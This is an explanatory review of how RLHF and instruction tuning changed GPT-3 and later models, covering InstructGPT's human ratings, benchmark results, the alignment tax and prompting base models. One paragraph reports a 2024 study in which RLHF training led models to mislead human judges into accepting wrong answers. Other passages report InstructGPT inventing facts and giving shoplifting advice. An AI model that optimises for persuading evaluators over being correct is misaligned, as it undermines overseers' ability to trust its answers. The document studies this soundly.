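Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised fine-tuned model ten times as large. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would score about 50%, since its summaries would be as good as theirs on average. A model trained on comparisons can score higher, because people can recognize a better summary than the one they would have written.

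Part of the feedback models' advantage came from writing longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of the gap between the feedback and SFT versions of their 6.7-billion-parameter model. After adjusting for length, they found that judges still preferred the feedback version's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

Human ratings of summaries rose and then fell as training optimized harder against an early reward model. Gao and colleagues later found the same pattern with a gold reward model. Eventually, people liked a summary less when the early reward model scored it higher.

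A summary's likelihood under the SFT model was a poor guide to its quality. When people compared two summaries from the feedback models, they preferred the more likely one no more than half the time. The reward models correctly predicted which summary people preferred 62% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect high-quality demonstrations that cost as much as their comparison data, so some of the gain may come from better data rather than from the switch from imitation to RL.

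### How OpenAI ran the InstructGPT evaluation

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to requests from OpenAI's customers. Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try the API's models. About 46% asked for a piece of text, such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. The rest included chat, rewriting and summarization.

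The researchers trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Contractors wrote nearly 90% of the SFT prompts, while customers supplied 80% of the reward-model prompts and all of the RL prompts. The test set contained about 3,200 prompts from customers whose prompts the researchers had not used in training.

The contractors came from the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. To be hired, they had to do well on a screening test of how well they flagged sensitive text, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' and how they responded to delicate requests. In the evaluation, they scored each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (for example, whether it made up facts) and ranked the outputs for each prompt. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested considering which output they would rather get from a customer assistant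 trying to help.

When the contractors labelled the training data, they put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. This difference makes it less likely that InstructGPT did well only because it had learned the exact standard its judges applied.

### How much each stage added

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). The figure fell to 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3 had a few-shot prefix, which is text placed before each prompt to get the model to follow instructions. Contractors also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without the prefix.

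Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, who both worked on the paper, held a small contest to choose the prefix. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and came up with two candidates, and they kept the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on a set of validation prompts. This was a sensible way to choose, since the reward model had learned from the contractors' rankings, but there were only four candidates. The 71% therefore compares InstructGPT with GPT-3 given a decent prompt, and a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

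Ratings rose clearly from plain GPT-3 to GPT-3 with the prefix, then to the SFT model, and then to the preference-tuned models. Mixing pretraining text into the RL stage made little difference to the ratings.

Running the reward model's function σ backwards turns each win rate into a score difference, which gives a rough way to compare the steps.

| 175B InstructGPT compared with | Contractors preferred InstructGPT | Score difference |
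|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix | 71 ± 4% | 0.90 |
| The SFT model | 73 ± 2% | 1.01 |

On this scale, the prefix alone covers 0.84 of the 1.73 points between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, or nearly half, and preference tuning covers 1.01 points. These add up to slightly more than the whole gap, which would put the SFT model just below GPT-3 with the prefix, although contractors rated the SFT model higher. The margins of error are large enough to explain the mismatch. A reasonable reading is that a good prompt can provide about half of the gain, SFT provides at least as much as the prompt, and preference tuning provides most of the rest.

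Even this rough split may give preference tuning too much credit. Its data consisted mostly of customers' prompts, like the test set, while SFT mostly used prompts that contractors had written. RL also started from a different model than the SFT model in the comparison. The SFT model was trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes, while RL's starting model was trained on them for two, with some pretraining text mixed in.

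Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors, later argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was not very important commercially, because "Imitation learning works nearly as well". A commenter's objection that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT is wrong, since ChatGPT came from a GPT-3.5 model and also had SFT on dialogue. Still, the ratings don't fit Christiano's view very well, because contractors preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model almost three times out of four. Customers might have cared less about the difference than people paid to look for it, though.

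### Doing the task and inventing less

The raters' answers to the yes-or-no questions help explain why they preferred InstructGPT. It was more likely than GPT-3 to attempt the right task, obey explicit constraints such as a two-paragraph limit, and use language suitable for a customer assistant.

InstructGPT also made up fewer facts than GPT-3 in closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing an article, where the answer should use only information in the prompt. Contractors found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's.

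One of the paper's examples shows both the improvement and its limits. Both models were asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 wrote the next step of the recipe, with a baking time and temperature. InstructGPT wrote a similar baking instruction and then gave a shopping list, but it included amounts that were not in the recipe, such as a pound of beef and eight ounces of mushrooms. A shopper could still use this list, but GPT-3's answer would not help.

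The SFT model invented facts even less often than InstructGPT. A chart in OpenAI's announcement gives rates of 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the SFT model and 17% for InstructGPT, though the paper's figure for InstructGPT is slightly higher. So preference tuning made the outputs more popular with raters but apparently doubled the rate of invented facts. Length may be part of the reason. Half of the demonstrations that contractors wrote for their own prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, and a model that learns to give such short answers has fewer chances to make things up.

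Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, many of which invite a common false belief, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. When each model was first given six example questions with answers, an automatic scorer rated 25% of GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 69% of InstructGPT's. Human raters found a much smaller improvement, which the researchers call "small but significant". Two of the benchmark's creators had pointed out to them that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains.

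In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. They changed this to "more often" in the NeurIPS conference version. The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, was an exception, doing slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. Contractors preferred this same model's outputs to those of the largest GPT-3.

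The researchers also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The preference-tuned models followed this instruction better than GPT-3 and tended to give true but uninformative answers instead of confident false ones. Some of the gain in truthfulness may therefore come from following instructions about uncertainty rather than knowing more facts.

### Toxicity, bias and false premises

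To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models complete unfinished sentences, some of them offensive. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful completion, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. Human ratings showed the same pattern.

When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. Automatic toxicity scores, which range from 0 to 1, averaged 0.40 for the largest InstructGPT and 0.29 for GPT-3. Tuning had made the model better at following instructions about tone, including harmful ones. Contractors rated the SFT model as the least toxic, but they also liked its completions least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many of these completions were very short or broken.

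The tests for social bias showed no improvement. One of them, Winogender, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as a mechanic telling a customer that "he" or "she" had finished a repair. The researchers measured how evenly a model divides its probability between the two, with a score of 1 for an even split. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT scored 0.737. When the models were asked to be respectful, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.696, while GPT-3's rose to 0.796. The score doesn't measure whether a model favoured the stereotype or its opposite. The researchers wrote that tuned models given instructions seemed more certain in general, whether or not their choices were stereotypical.

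InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 wrote a mock-mystical dialogue about the flavour of the awakened mind. InstructGPT replied that there were many theories, and that some experts believed eating a sock helped the brain come out of its altered state, but that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to reject them.

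InstructGPT's answer about socks is written in the style of a careful expert, so the experts it invents are more misleading than GPT-3's obvious nonsense. InstructGPT could also hedge too much, as in its answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin. It did worse when a request combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

Following instructions also made the model more useful for harmful purposes. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 listed other questions, including how to get an ex-girlfriend back, while InstructGPT gave practical advice on shoplifting. The contractors had put helpfulness first during training, and the researchers left teaching the model to refuse for later work.

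### Tuning on customers' prompts or on public datasets

To test whether instruction tuning of any kind could explain the gains, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two existing collections of language tasks with written instructions. They trained each version on about a million examples and kept the checkpoint that the reward model scored highest.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time (both ±4 percentage points). The FLAN and T0 versions did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix, but worse than the SFT model, which was trained on only about 13,000 prompts.

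The researchers give two reasons. First, public datasets favour tasks that a program can mark easily, such as classification and question answering. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, the datasets lack the variety of real requests, because it is hard to collect a wide range of inputs that real users would care about.

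InstructGPT had an advantage here because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. The result might have been different on a test made of classification tasks. But the comparison shows that the amount of tuning data mattered less than how well the data matched what people asked for.

### The cost compared with pretraining

OpenAI measured the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work that a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

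| Training run (175B models) | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RL with pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

SFT and RL together come to about 1.8%. These figures don't include the contractors' work, which is a large part of the method's cost. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelling for the summarization study.

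Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF did more to make the models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, since contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. For OpenAI's customers at the time, spending money on tuning was therefore probably better than spending it on training a larger base model. But the contractors judged how helpful the answers seemed, so their preference doesn't mean that the small model had caught up with the large one in knowledge or reasoning.

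### Was the comparison fair to GPT-3?

The test prompts may have favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for early InstructGPT models. Many were plain instructions of the kind that GPT-3 tends to continue instead of answering. The researchers repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, which were more often unfinished documents, such as a numbered list of baby names that stops after "Theo". The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

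This check is the most informative in the paper because it helps explain why people preferred the tuned models. If GPT-3's only problem had been treating instructions as lists of exercises, most of its disadvantage should have disappeared on prompts written to prevent that. It didn't, so tuning must also have improved the answers in other ways, perhaps by making them more accurate or giving them a style that contractors liked.

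InstructGPT might also have benefited from learning the personal tastes of its raters, the same contractors who had produced its training data. The researchers hired a second group, who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Reward models predicted the preferences of contractors left out of training with 69.6% accuracy, close to the 72.4% they reached on contractors in their training data.

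But the new contractors came from the same two companies, so the test is weak evidence about people in general. Nineteen members of the original team answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters of them were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. More than 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI's researchers had also written the instructions that defined a good answer.

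The original team of contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, and the second group 77%. The researchers collected only one contractor's judgement for most comparisons, so a different contractor would have reversed roughly a quarter of the labels. Random disagreement can't explain InstructGPT's advantage, because it pushes win rates towards 50%. A bias that most of the contractors shared could explain some of it, and would also raise their agreement rate.

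GPT-3 may also be more sensitive to its decoding settings. For the additional examples in the paper's appendix, the researchers sampled from InstructGPT at temperature 1 but from GPT-3 at 0.7, because GPT-3 performs poorly at high temperatures. They say this slightly disadvantages InstructGPT. GPT-3's poor performance at high temperatures fits the idea that a base model assigns more probability to bad tokens, and that lowering the temperature partly removes this excess.

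### Accuracy and hidden ability

A preference for one answer is only weak evidence that it is more accurate. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in 900 texts, most written by language models, and another group rate the texts' overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered it much less.

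The researchers then carefully checked some outputs themselves and found that crowdworkers had missed factual errors, especially in confidently written text. The InstructGPT ratings may be more reliable, because OpenAI trained and supervised its contractors more closely and the models in this study weren't GPT-3 models. Still, contractors who had to judge requests on almost any subject could not have checked every claim.

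Human approval may also fail to rise with correctness when training rewards only correctness. In an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers rewarded a model only when its answer was right or its program passed every test. The model became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the reward ignored the model's explanations, which stayed unconvincing, so judges often said they were unsure. Training on an ordinary, imperfect reward raised approval more, but it also led people to accept more wrong answers. InstructGPT's 85% win rate could therefore reflect gains in both accuracy and persuasiveness, and the win rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

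Contractors judged only the output GPT-3 happened to give, so the ratings also don't measure what it was able to do. It might have answered well on another attempt or with a different prompt. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the largest GPT-3 chose the right ending 78% of the time, and the smallest InstructGPT only 55%. Contractors still preferred the small model's outputs, presumably because it more often applied the ability it had to the customer's request.

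## Benchmark scores from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which a program can mark. It measures only whether answers are correct, while the InstructGPT ratings combined correctness with how much people liked the answers. Tuned models usually beat their base models when the prompt contains no worked examples. Adding a few examples often shrinks the advantage and sometimes puts the base model ahead.

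### Turning datasets into instructions

In 2021, two research groups tested whether training a model on many tasks, all written as instructions, would improve its performance on kinds of task it had not been trained on. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing language datasets. Datasets for natural language inference contain pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first implies the second. A template turns each pair into a question, such as "Can we conclude from the first sentence that the second is true?", followed by the possible answers. Some templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review with a given sentiment instead of the sentiment of a given review.

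The researchers fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on these requests and called the result FLAN. They sorted the datasets into 12 groups of similar tasks, and for each test they left the entire group being tested out of the fine-tuning. When they tested inference, for example, the model had seen no inference datasets during fine-tuning.

On zero-shot prompts, FLAN did much better than its base model and beat the largest GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The comparison with the base model is better evidence of what tuning does, because GPT-3 had different pretraining. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on the same datasets with the instructions removed. That version averaged about 37% on new tasks, compared with 55% for FLAN, so training on many tasks was not enough by itself.

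FLAN gained little on tasks that are already next-token prediction, such as choosing the most sensible end to a sentence, because an instruction is mostly redundant there. It beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference. Tuned models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse than their base models on new tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

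Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues had more success with a small model in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). Their model, T0, has 11 billion parameters, and dozens of contributors wrote its training prompts in different styles. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which is 16 times as large, on 9 of 11 datasets that T0 had not trained on. T0 started from a different kind of model, which had first learned to fill gaps in text, so the result doesn't directly contradict FLAN's. On HellaSwag, T0's median score rose from about 34% to 58% when the researchers removed the instruction from the prompt. Like FLAN, T0 gained nothing from an instruction when the task was only to continue a passage.

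Both projects tuned models on public datasets and improved their scores on other public datasets. But OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3 models tuned on those projects' training datasets almost 80% of the time.

### Six OpenAI models on 21 datasets

Ye and colleagues provide the broadest set of scores for the GPT-3 family. They tested davinci, code-davinci-002 and four tuned models on nine types of language-understanding tasks, using 21 datasets in English and Chinese. The tasks include judging sentiment, answering questions about a passage, finding names in a text and labelling parts of speech.

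A score on a test like this is roughly the product of two numbers: the share of outputs that contain a usable answer, and the share of usable answers that are correct. Separating the two explains many of davinci's results. With zero-shot prompts about restaurant reviews, davinci gave a usable answer only 13% of the time. About three quarters of those answers were correct, but Ye and colleagues counted unusable outputs as wrong, so davinci scored 10%. With three examples in the prompt, every output was usable and 99% were correct. This shows that davinci could already judge the reviews, but the zero-shot prompt rarely got it to do so.

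On some datasets, the word "Answer" at the end of the prompt made nearly as much difference. When Ye and colleagues removed it, the share of usable answers fell from 87% to 13% for laptop reviews. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, the share fell from 100% to zero. For film reviews it stayed at about 95%, perhaps because a film review can naturally continue with a verdict.

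Examples did not always help. On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset with three possible labels, davinci always gave a usable answer without examples, but it was right only 30% of the time, about the same as guessing. Three examples raised this to just 34%. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, it scored 50% with or without examples. In these cases davinci used the right format but lacked the ability to answer correctly, or at least three examples weren't enough to elicit it.

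### What examples do for base and tuned models

In both matched pairs, the tuned model compared better with its base model without examples than with three. Without examples, text-davinci-001 beat davinci on all 15 datasets where it gave enough usable answers to score. With three examples, davinci was ahead on 12 of the 21 datasets. In the GPT-3.5 family, text-davinci-002 beat its base model, code-davinci-002, on 12 datasets without examples but on only 5 with three. Many of the gaps are small, and Ye and colleagues tested the base models on just 100 questions per dataset, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

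One of the clearest differences is on SemEval Laptop, where the prompt names a feature of a laptop and asks whether a reviewer's opinion of it is positive, negative or neutral. With three examples, code-davinci-002 scored 97.0% and text-davinci-002 scored 85.4%. The table covers this dataset and five others. Each cell gives the score without examples, then the score with three, averaged over three prompts.

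| Dataset | code-davinci-002 (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval Laptop (sentiment) | 93 → 97 | 86 → 85 | 84 → 86 | 86 → 91 |
| ACE 2005 (finding names) | 25 → 67 | 36 → 36 | 37 → 54 | 33 → 48 |
| MNLI (inference) | 48 → 75 | 53 → 70 | 64 → 72 | 69 → 69 |
| QQP (do two questions match?) | 38 → 79 | 63 → 80 | 81 → 83 | 79 → 81 |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 51 → 57 | 61 → 62 | 62 → 63 | 66 → 58 |
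| SQuAD 1.1 (questions on a passage) | 84 → 87 | 79 → 83 | 67 → 90 | 55 → 81 |

On QQP, tuning and examples seem to have had similar effects. Tuning raised the zero-shot score from 38 to 63 in text-davinci-002 and to 81 in text-davinci-003, while three examples raised the base model's score to 79. On ACE 2005, examples raised the base model's score by 42 points but left text-davinci-002's score unchanged, so text-davinci-002 apparently used them much less effectively. On Winograd, however, text-davinci-002 stayed ahead of its base model even when both had examples, so tuning may have improved the answers there and not only their format.

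In a post tracing ChatGPT's abilities back through the GPT-3.5 models, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) argued that tuning mostly unlocks abilities the base model already has. They argued that it also somewhat weakens in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and that OpenAI gave up some of this ability in ChatGPT for better dialogue.

Ye and colleagues' scores mostly fit this account, but the tuned models did not entirely lose the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. On ACE 2005, three examples raised text-davinci-003's score by 17 points and gpt-3.5-turbo's by 16, so both used examples better than text-davinci-002 did. One possible reason is that OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003, as it had for InstructGPT, but the company has not confirmed this.

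The largest drop in few-shot performance came between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained with FeedME, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Imitating highly rated answers was apparently enough to weaken in-context learning, although Ye and colleagues describe the losses as a drawback of alignment and connect them with RLHF.

The researchers also altered the questions to see whether the models would still get them right. In one version of the laptop test, they reversed each review's opinion of the named feature. With three examples, code-davinci-002 fell from 97% to 64%, text-davinci-002 from 85% to 57% and gpt-3.5-turbo from 90% to 54%. Across the other tasks, too, the later models were generally no more robust than the earlier ones.

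### Correct answers that score badly

In the table, gpt-3.5-turbo has the lowest zero-shot score on SQuAD, although most people would have chosen it to answer their questions. This is largely because of how SQuAD is scored. Its reference answers are short phrases copied from the passage, and its main score, F1, measures how many words an answer shares with the reference.

One of the study's example questions asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared at Lourdes in 1858, and the reference answer is "Saint Bernadette Soubirous". Suppose a model replies, "The Virgin Mary appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous." Not counting "The", the reply has seven words, three of which match the reference. F1 is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in both answers, so this correct answer scores 6/10, or 60%. It scores zero under the stricter exact-match rule.

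Ye and colleagues point out that gpt-3.5-turbo tends to answer in complete sentences. Its exact-match score rose from about 28% without examples to 64% with three, because the examples showed it that a short phrase was enough. Its F1 score also rose, from 55 to 81, but stayed below the base model's 87, so marking may not explain the whole difference between the models.

Part-of-speech tagging showed a similar pattern. On two English datasets, gpt-3.5-turbo did not produce the required format when given no examples or one. With three examples, it labelled 77% of the words correctly on the larger dataset. A person asking about grammar might have been happy with the answers it gave with fewer examples, but a program could not have read the labels from them.

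Ye and colleagues conclude that RLHF made responses more human-like but did little to improve performance directly, since text-davinci-003 scored about the same as text-davinci-002 on most tasks. Their results are somewhat more favourable to RLHF than their conclusion. Without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 scored 11 points higher on MNLI and 18 points higher on QQP. It scored 12 points lower on SQuAD, but 7 points higher when both models were given three examples.

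### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

OpenAI had already found that RLHF could lower benchmark scores. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with RLHF on customers' prompts alone, its performance fell below GPT-3's on four public datasets: SQuAD, HellaSwag, French-to-English translation, and DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. The researchers wanted to avoid this drop, known as an alignment tax, partly because it gives people a reason to use a less aligned model that is better at the task.

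The training prompts plausibly explain the declines in reading comprehension and translation. Only 2.6% of customers' prompts were questions to be answered from a supplied text, and almost all of the data was in English. The reward would therefore have done little to preserve these skills while the model's parameters changed to suit other requests.

PPO-ptx, which mixes next-token training on pretraining text into RLHF, reduced the declines in score on all of these datasets. The final InstructGPT models scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained behind on DROP, SQuAD and translation. In separate tests, Ouyang and colleagues found a weight for the pretraining text that reversed the declines on DROP and SQuAD with very little reduction in reward.

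A stronger KL penalty repaired less of the loss, even when the researchers measured it against GPT-3 instead of the fine-tuned model that RL started from. Using GPT-3 pulled InstructGPT directly towards the model with the better scores, but only on customers' prompts. Staying close to GPT-3 on requests for stories and advertisements may do little to preserve the ability to translate French.

### Larger models and GPT-4's exams

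The tax also depends on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models lost accuracy on a wide range of benchmarks. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot prompts and stayed about the same on few-shot prompts.

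FLAN showed a similar split between small and large models, so capacity may be part of the explanation. A large model may be able to learn a new way of responding while overwriting less of what it learned earlier. But InstructGPT still lost performance on some benchmarks at 175 billion parameters, so size doesn't always prevent the loss. The choice of tests probably matters too. Bai and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, where a model only has to identify the right answer, while the InstructGPT tests that showed lasting losses required the model to write one.

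RLHF barely changed the average multiple-choice score of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%, although scores rose on some exams and fell on others. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed the base model's capability.

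This comparison suited the base model, because the prompts included worked examples that showed the format. OpenAI did not compare the two versions on written answers, where its method would probably have favoured a model that follows instructions. The exam averages are good evidence that GPT-4 kept its knowledge through RLHF, but they don't show how often the base model would have used that knowledge if asked a question without examples. They also don't reflect the loss of calibration that the same report describes.

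### The tax in newer models

Preference tuning can still lower benchmark scores. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models with DPO on the human comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. They averaged scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, science questions, instruction following, code and mathematics. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so the results show the effect of additional preference tuning, not the difference between a base model and a chat model.

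After training on all the harmlessness comparisons, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 76.9% to 71.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 81.5% to 80.0%. When Kim and colleagues trained each model on a selected 5% of the data, the losses were smaller, at 0.9 points for Llama and 0.1 for Qwen.

Most of that improvement came from using less data, since a random 5% also cut Llama's loss to 1.1 points. The careful selection mattered more for how well the model learned the preferences, which Kim and colleagues measured by how often it gave a higher probability to the response that people had preferred. For Llama, this rose by 10.8 points with the selected data, 8.7 with the full dataset, and 7.0 with the random sample.

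One of their selection rules helps explain where the tax comes from. For each comparison, they calculated how strongly the model favoured one response over the other before training. They then divided the comparisons into five equal groups by this measure and trained a separate copy of Llama on each. Benchmark scores fell by 0.1 points for the copy trained on the group where the model's preference was weakest, and by 3.5 points for the copy trained on the group where it was strongest. The second copy also learned the least about people's preferences. If the model already favours the response people chose, there is little left to learn, and if it strongly favours the other response, training has to change its parameters a lot to reverse that preference.

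### Do tuned models know less about how common things are?

Preference tuning pulls a model away from the proportions it learned from text, so one might expect base models to know more about how common things are in the world. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested this knowledge in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, using large surveys and official statistics about the US population.

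One of their questions is whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with "yes" and "no" as options A and B. The researchers take the model's probabilities for the two letters and rescale them to add up to 100%. If A gets 1% and B gets 3%, the model's estimate for "yes" is 25%. They then compare this estimate with the survey data. A score of 0 means the model did no better than a simple guess that uses no knowledge of the population, and 100 means its estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the data.

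Plečko and colleagues compared five matched pairs of base and tuned models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek families on 94 questions that combined several characteristics, such as age, sex and income. In every pair, the tuned model's overall score was equal to or better than the base model's. Tuning raised some individual scores from zero. It lowered scores less often, mainly in the DeepSeek and Gemma families.

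But all the scores were low. In the main results for questions of this kind, the best tuned model averaged 17 out of 100 when the researchers used the letter probabilities, and 33 when they asked it directly for a percentage. These results are weak evidence that tuning improves a model's knowledge of populations, and better evidence that base models had little of this knowledge to lose in tuning. People don't write about themselves in proportion to their numbers, so a model can match the proportions in its training text and still be wrong about the population.

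The scoring method probably also kept the gap between base and tuned models small. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the answer letters, so a base model wasn't penalized for giving most of its probability to some other continuation. A customer would have seen that continuation instead of an answer.

### Recovering from an unlikely word

Tuning makes a much larger difference when a model has to write a long solution and something goes wrong partway through. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoding-Level Taboo*. Whenever a model's most likely next token would begin a new word, they blocked it, and the model had to continue with the second most likely token. They left the rest of each word alone because blocking tokens in the middle of words produced nonsense.

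The researchers tested every model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, and gave each one two worked examples. For each model, they took the problems it had solved without interference and counted how many it still solved with its first choices blocked.

| Model | Base model still correct | Tuned model still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% |
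| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% |

In three of the four families, the tuned model recovered far more often than the base model, even though blocking forced it to use a less likely replacement word. The tuned model had given more probability to its first choice, which left less for the alternatives. The gap between base and tuned models remained when Kamijo and colleagues used random sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.

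The experiment simulates how errors build up in long answers. Kamijo and colleagues examined failures from the tuned Llama model, and in many of them the solution never reached an answer. In one, the model kept repeating that 60/2 is 30 and 30/2 is 15 until it ran out of space. If tuning makes a model better at recovering from errors, it could improve long answers even when the base model knows every step.

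The study's other benchmarks are less informative or show less benefit. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of single facts, base and tuned models kept similar shares of their correct answers, probably because a short answer has less room for error. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the blocked token is often the letter of the correct answer, so the scores are weak evidence about reasoning. On code, where a keyword such as "return" usually has no synonym, nearly every model scored zero.

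### Differences between model families

Llama-3.1-8B stands out in both 2026 studies. Tuning barely improved its ability to recover from blocked words, and the tuned version lost more than Qwen did from additional preference tuning on the same comparisons. Kamijo and colleagues point to differences in how developers tune their models. Tuning concentrated more probability on the model's first choices in the other three families, but not in Llama.

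Model size also matters. On 100 problems, blocking left the base Llama-3.1-70B with 36% of its normal accuracy and the tuned version with 75%. So tuning can produce this ability in the Llama family, but apparently only in a larger model. Among the Qwen models, the tuned version was no better than the base at half a billion parameters, but at 32 billion it kept 93% of its correct answers, compared with 59% for the base model.

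Finished models from different companies also differ in pretraining data, tuning data and the order of training stages. Any of these could explain why Llama behaves differently. Finding out would require tuning the same base model with several companies' recipes, which neither study did.

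## Improving base models with prompts and sampling settings alone

Researchers can test how much of a base model's weakness comes from the way people use it by changing only the prompt or the rules for picking tokens. If the model then answers well, it already had the ability. A bad answer is less informative, because a better prompt might exist. OpenAI's few-shot prefix for GPT-3, which reduced InstructGPT's lead, was the best of only four candidates. Later researchers have searched much harder, mostly with open-weight models.

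### Showing a base model how to answer

*In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) tested the 13-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2 on 300 requests, including creative writing and brainstorming. For each request, a program searched about 9,700 other requests, each paired with a response from gpt-3.5-turbo, and put about nine of the most similar pairs in the prompt as examples. The model then wrote its answer, and the program cut it off if the model started a new question. GPT-4 compared the answer with one from text-davinci-003.

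Adding examples raised the base model's win rate in these comparisons from 11% to 78% without changing its parameters. Meta's chat-tuned version of the same model won 84%. Random examples from the collection brought the base model to 63%, so most of the gain came from showing it what an answer looks like, whatever the topic. Llama 2 is newer than GPT-3, so examples might not have put davinci ahead of text-davinci-003.

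### URIAL

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) got strong results from base models using prompts with only three examples, the same three for every request. They designed this method, URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"), after finding that base and tuned models usually agree on the most likely next token.

A URIAL prompt is about 1,000 tokens long. It opens with a system prompt, a general instruction to be a helpful and honest assistant that gives well-structured answers and may decline controversial requests. Three questions with answers follow, under the headings "Query" and "Answer". The user's request then appears under another "Query" heading, and the prompt ends with another "Answer" heading, so the natural continuation is an answer in the same style.

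The researchers wrote the example answers in a particular style. The URIAL answer to a question about common types of renewable energy greets the user, describes each type in a numbered list, sums up and invites more questions, where a plain answer would just list the types. Another example, about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, follows the same pattern. In the remaining example, someone asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole their money, and the answer declines sympathetically and suggests going to the authorities.

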